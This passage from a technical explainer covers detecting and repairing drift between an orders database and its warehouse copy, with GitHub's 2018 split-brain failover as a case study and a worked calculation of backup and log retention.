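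To preserve the evidence, the shop saves the 40 rows with their version numbers, the comparison's output, the service's logs and checkpoints, and the configuration. It also stops the automatic deletion of old backups.

At 80 deletes an hour, 40 leftover rows could mean that the service lost every delete for half an hour, or some deletes over a longer period. The application's records may show when staff deleted the orders. If they don't, engineers can use 14 daily warehouse backups to narrow the start of the losses to a day. They restore the middle backup, check whether it already contains a row that should have been deleted by then, and repeat with the half of the range that contains the start. This takes at most four restores.

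When the source and the copy differ, the source is normally right, but after a failover the warehouse may hold the only record of a real purchase that never reached the standby. That purchase looks the same as a leftover row on the comparison's list, so the shop has to check each of the 40 rows against something independent, such as payment records, before it deletes anything.

Repair can delete rows as well as insert them. The manual for Percona's companion repair tool, *pt-table-sync*, recommends making a backup and doing a dry run that prints the statements first. To repair a replica, the tool makes its changes on the source, so that they reach the replica in order with all other changes. The shop can do something similar for missing or wrong rows by setting an order's status to its current value, which produces a new change event. But the event omits a long note that hasn't changed, so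 it can't restore a note that the service erased. An order that no longer exists at the source can't produce an event, so this method can't remove it from the copy.

The repair program therefore writes to the warehouse directly. It notes the current log position, reads the order from the source, then writes the row or marks it as deleted, with that position as its version. The `MERGE` statement's version check prevents this write from overwriting a newer change. If the program noted the position after the read, the warehouse would reject changes that arrived between the two steps. The program should also have a limit on deletions, so that it stops if, for example, it is about to delete 4 million orders when the comparison found 40.

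Percona's normal one-way repair issues deletes, but its experimental two-way mode doesn't handle them. Percona's manual warns that replacing a row in a table with cascading rules can delete the rows that depend on it.

The shop repeats the full comparison after the repair, and again after the next failover to test whether the cause is gone. It then reruns the reports for the affected period.

Some teams automate both comparison and repair. Google Drive's checks automatically correct mismatches between files and folder listings, which in 2013 turned a potential emergency into a bug that could wait until Monday. In the orders service, automatic nightly repair could remove the symptoms and let the fault continue for years. Repairs should raise an alarm even when they succeed, and any repair that deletes more than a handful of rows should wait for a person's approval.

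### Forty-three seconds at GitHub

A team repairing a copy can usually trust the source. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes an exception, in which each side held valid data that the other lacked. At 22:52 UTC, maintenance work cut GitHub's main East Coast data centre off from the network hub for 43 seconds. Failover software made the West Coast databases the primaries, and when the link returned, GitHub's applications began writing there.

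The East Coast servers held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West. By the time the engineers understood the situation, the West held almost 40 minutes of writes that the East lacked. Switching back would have discarded those writes, so the engineers kept the West Coast data, restored the East Coast databases from backups taken every four hours, and let them catch up with the West. They also paused some features to protect data they had already received.

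Restoring several terabytes of data took hours. At 06:51 the team expected to finish in about two hours, but new writes slowed the replicas as the working day began in Europe and then the United States, and the last ones did not catch up until 16:24. The service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the network failure.

There were few unreplicated writes, with 954 in one of the busiest database clusters. GitHub saved the logs that contained them and sorted the writes into those it could merge automatically and those it had to ask users about. Some users had already repeated their actions. GitHub was still working on this when it published its account on 30 October, nine days after the failure.

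GitHub's alarms went off within two minutes, so it spent almost all of the day on repair. A team with a silent error also has to discover the error, and its logs may expire before then.

### How long to keep logs and backups

To repair an error, the shop needs a backup from before the error began and the changes made since. The worst case is an error that starts just after a comparison has read the affected rows. The shop then has to wait one full interval for the next comparison, plus the time the comparison takes, the time until somebody reads the alarm, and the time to find the cause. Retention must be longer than the sum:

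retention > interval + comparison + response + diagnosis

Suppose a comparison and its re-check take up to a day, the alarm may go unread over a three-day weekend, and diagnosis takes two days. Together, these delays can add up to six days to any interval between comparisons.

| Comparison schedule | Longest interval | Retention must exceed | Are 14 days of backups enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | 1 day | 7 days | Yes |
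| Every Sunday | 7 days | 13 days | Barely |
| One fourteenth of the table each night | 14 days | 20 days | No |
| Once a month | 31 days | 37 days | No |

Google checks most of Gmail's data daily, so its developers can expect to learn of such bugs within 24 hours, but it spreads its largest check over 10 to 14 days to save computing power. If the shop spread its check over that long, its present backups would not go back far enough. Comparing 10 million rows takes little enough computing power that the shop should do it every night.

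Neither Kafka's 24-hour tombstones nor PostgreSQL's log lasts long enough even for the nightly schedule, so the shop should keep its own archive of change events. At about 74,000 changes a day, 60 days come to 4.4 million events, or about 4.4 gigabytes at one kilobyte each. Sixty days is a reasonable target because Google reports that most of its data integrity problems are found within that time. In the music case, the faulty program first ran on 6 February and an engineer found the damage 30 days later, on 7 March. Backup tapes still held 436,223 of the roughly 600,000 tracks. The rest had disappeared before Google backed them up, and Google recovered them by using the originals from its store and having users' devices upload tracks again.

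Data can also expire during a repair. While GitHub worked through its backlog, it dropped about 200,000 notifications to other systems because they had passed an internal time limit, which it then raised. An engineer who pauses the orders service for a long repair should first check every expiry time between the source and the warehouse.

If a shop retains events for longer, its archive still contains the names and notes of customers who asked for the removal of their data, and buying more disks doesn't solve this. An archived delete, like a tombstone, can omit these details, but inserts and updates cannot. Events with customer details have to expire on the date set by law or by the shop's own promise. If that date is 30 days away, the shop has to find its errors before then.
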